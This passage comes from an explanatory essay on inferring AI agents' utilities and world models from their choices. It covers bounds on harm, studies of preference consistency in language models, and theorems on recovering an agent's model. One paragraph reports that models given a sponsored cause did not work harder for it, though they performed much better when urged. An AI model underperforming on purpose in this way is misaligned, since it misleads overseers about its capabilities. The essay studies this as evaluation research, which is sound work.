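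Beliefs about harm are a little easier to bound. A treatment harms a patient, on the definition they use, if the patient would have done better with the alternative. Their printed bounds contain an error, because if both treatments always worked, the formula would imply that choosing either one harms everybody. If the chosen treatment works for a share s₁ of patients and the alternative for a share s₀, the correct bounds are

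max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁)

In the medical example, the AI could believe that choosing B over A harms nobody, or that it harms up to 40% of patients.

### Do language models have a stable utility?

All of these bounds require data on every decision, including the bad ones. An agent that always makes the best choice produces no data on the others, so observers would need records from when it was still exploring, or experiments that force it to choose differently. The theory also leaves out feedback loops, sampling error, and agents that refuse certain actions regardless of expected utility.

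For agents built on language models, the bigger question is whether they maximize anything observers can measure. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, as one would expect from an agent with stable preferences.

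The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. When the model had ranked that outcome highly, judges preferred its work only 51.2% of the time, close to chance. The models could have done better, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when they were simply urged to try harder. They also paid some attention to the sponsor, because their work got worse when the cause was harmful. The utilities predicted more choices of the same kind but not how hard the models would work for what they had chosen.

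Even the choices are less orderly than one would expect from the 94%. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer that outcome when it is improved. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. GPT-5.4's preference never weakened as the outcome improved 41% of the time without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, but extrapolating from a fitted utility relies on this kind of consistency.

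*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the theory. The researchers gave models medical cases and asked separately for the probability of illness and for a decision to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The estimated weights reproduced 61% to 82% of the decisions, while the weights that the models reported when asked reproduced only 24% to 60%, so observing an agent's decisions is a better way to learn its goals than asking about them.

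Yamin and colleagues then added the correct probability of illness to the prompt. If a model had fixed costs, this would change only its beliefs, and observers could predict how much its decisions would improve. But the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. The added probability also changed the costs that the models acted on, making them less willing to defer. When the researchers instead told the models which costs to use, the correlation was 0.56. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) likewise reports that minor changes in context can substantially alter the preferences a model expresses.

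A prompt that changes the agent's utility is a more serious problem than a proxy goal. The formula p·g − (1 − p) treats the share p of cases as known because it assumes that nothing changes for them. If the utility changes, the agent may choose differently even in cases identical to past ones, and the true preference gap can lie outside the bounds. None of the relaxed versions allows for this.

An agent that acts for a user must also estimate the user's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates from six models, using examples involving flights, apartments and hotels. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce.

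These results don't rule out a stable utility in narrower cases. A coding agent trained heavily to pass tests may pursue that goal reliably even if its opinions about countries are inconsistent. Before relying on the bounds, developers would have to check this for their own agent by fitting a utility in some settings and using it to predict the agent's choices in others.

### Recovering the agent's model

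The theorems seem to have drawn no direct reply so far, but related work suggests ways to learn more about an agent's model instead of assuming that it is grounded. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue any goal from a large set. Observers give the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice reveals which way it is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error in the estimate is at most

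√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and f is its maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent. If P is 0.5, an agent that handles 51-step goals with an f of 0.5 reveals the probability to within 0.14. In experiments with a simulated environment of 20 states, the method worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

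In one version of the theorem, the agent only has to act nearly optimally according to its own model, and the method recovers that model, including its mistakes. With this result, observers in Bellot and colleagues' setting would no longer have to start by assuming that the agent's beliefs match the observers' data.

Richens and colleagues prove that the method can recover nothing from an agent that pursues only immediate results, and an AI that makes one choice per patient is close to that case. Their proof also assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

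Even a perfect estimate of these probabilities might not be enough to predict what the agent would do after an intervention. The two models of the medical AI imply the same probabilities for each treatment, so the method couldn't distinguish them unless the AI could also choose to give the second drug. Richens and colleagues argue more generally that adapting to a new environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one.

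An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that performs well across a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). If the agent is optimal and observers know its utility, they can exactly identify the causal structure behind that utility from its choices across those changes. The gap between the two medical models would then disappear, but only because observers had already watched the AI choose treatments under many interventions, including some on blood pressure.

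Developers who worry about a particular condition can get most of this benefit by imposing it on a random sample of test tasks. As long as the agent behaves the same way outside tests, they don't have to infer its utility or its model.
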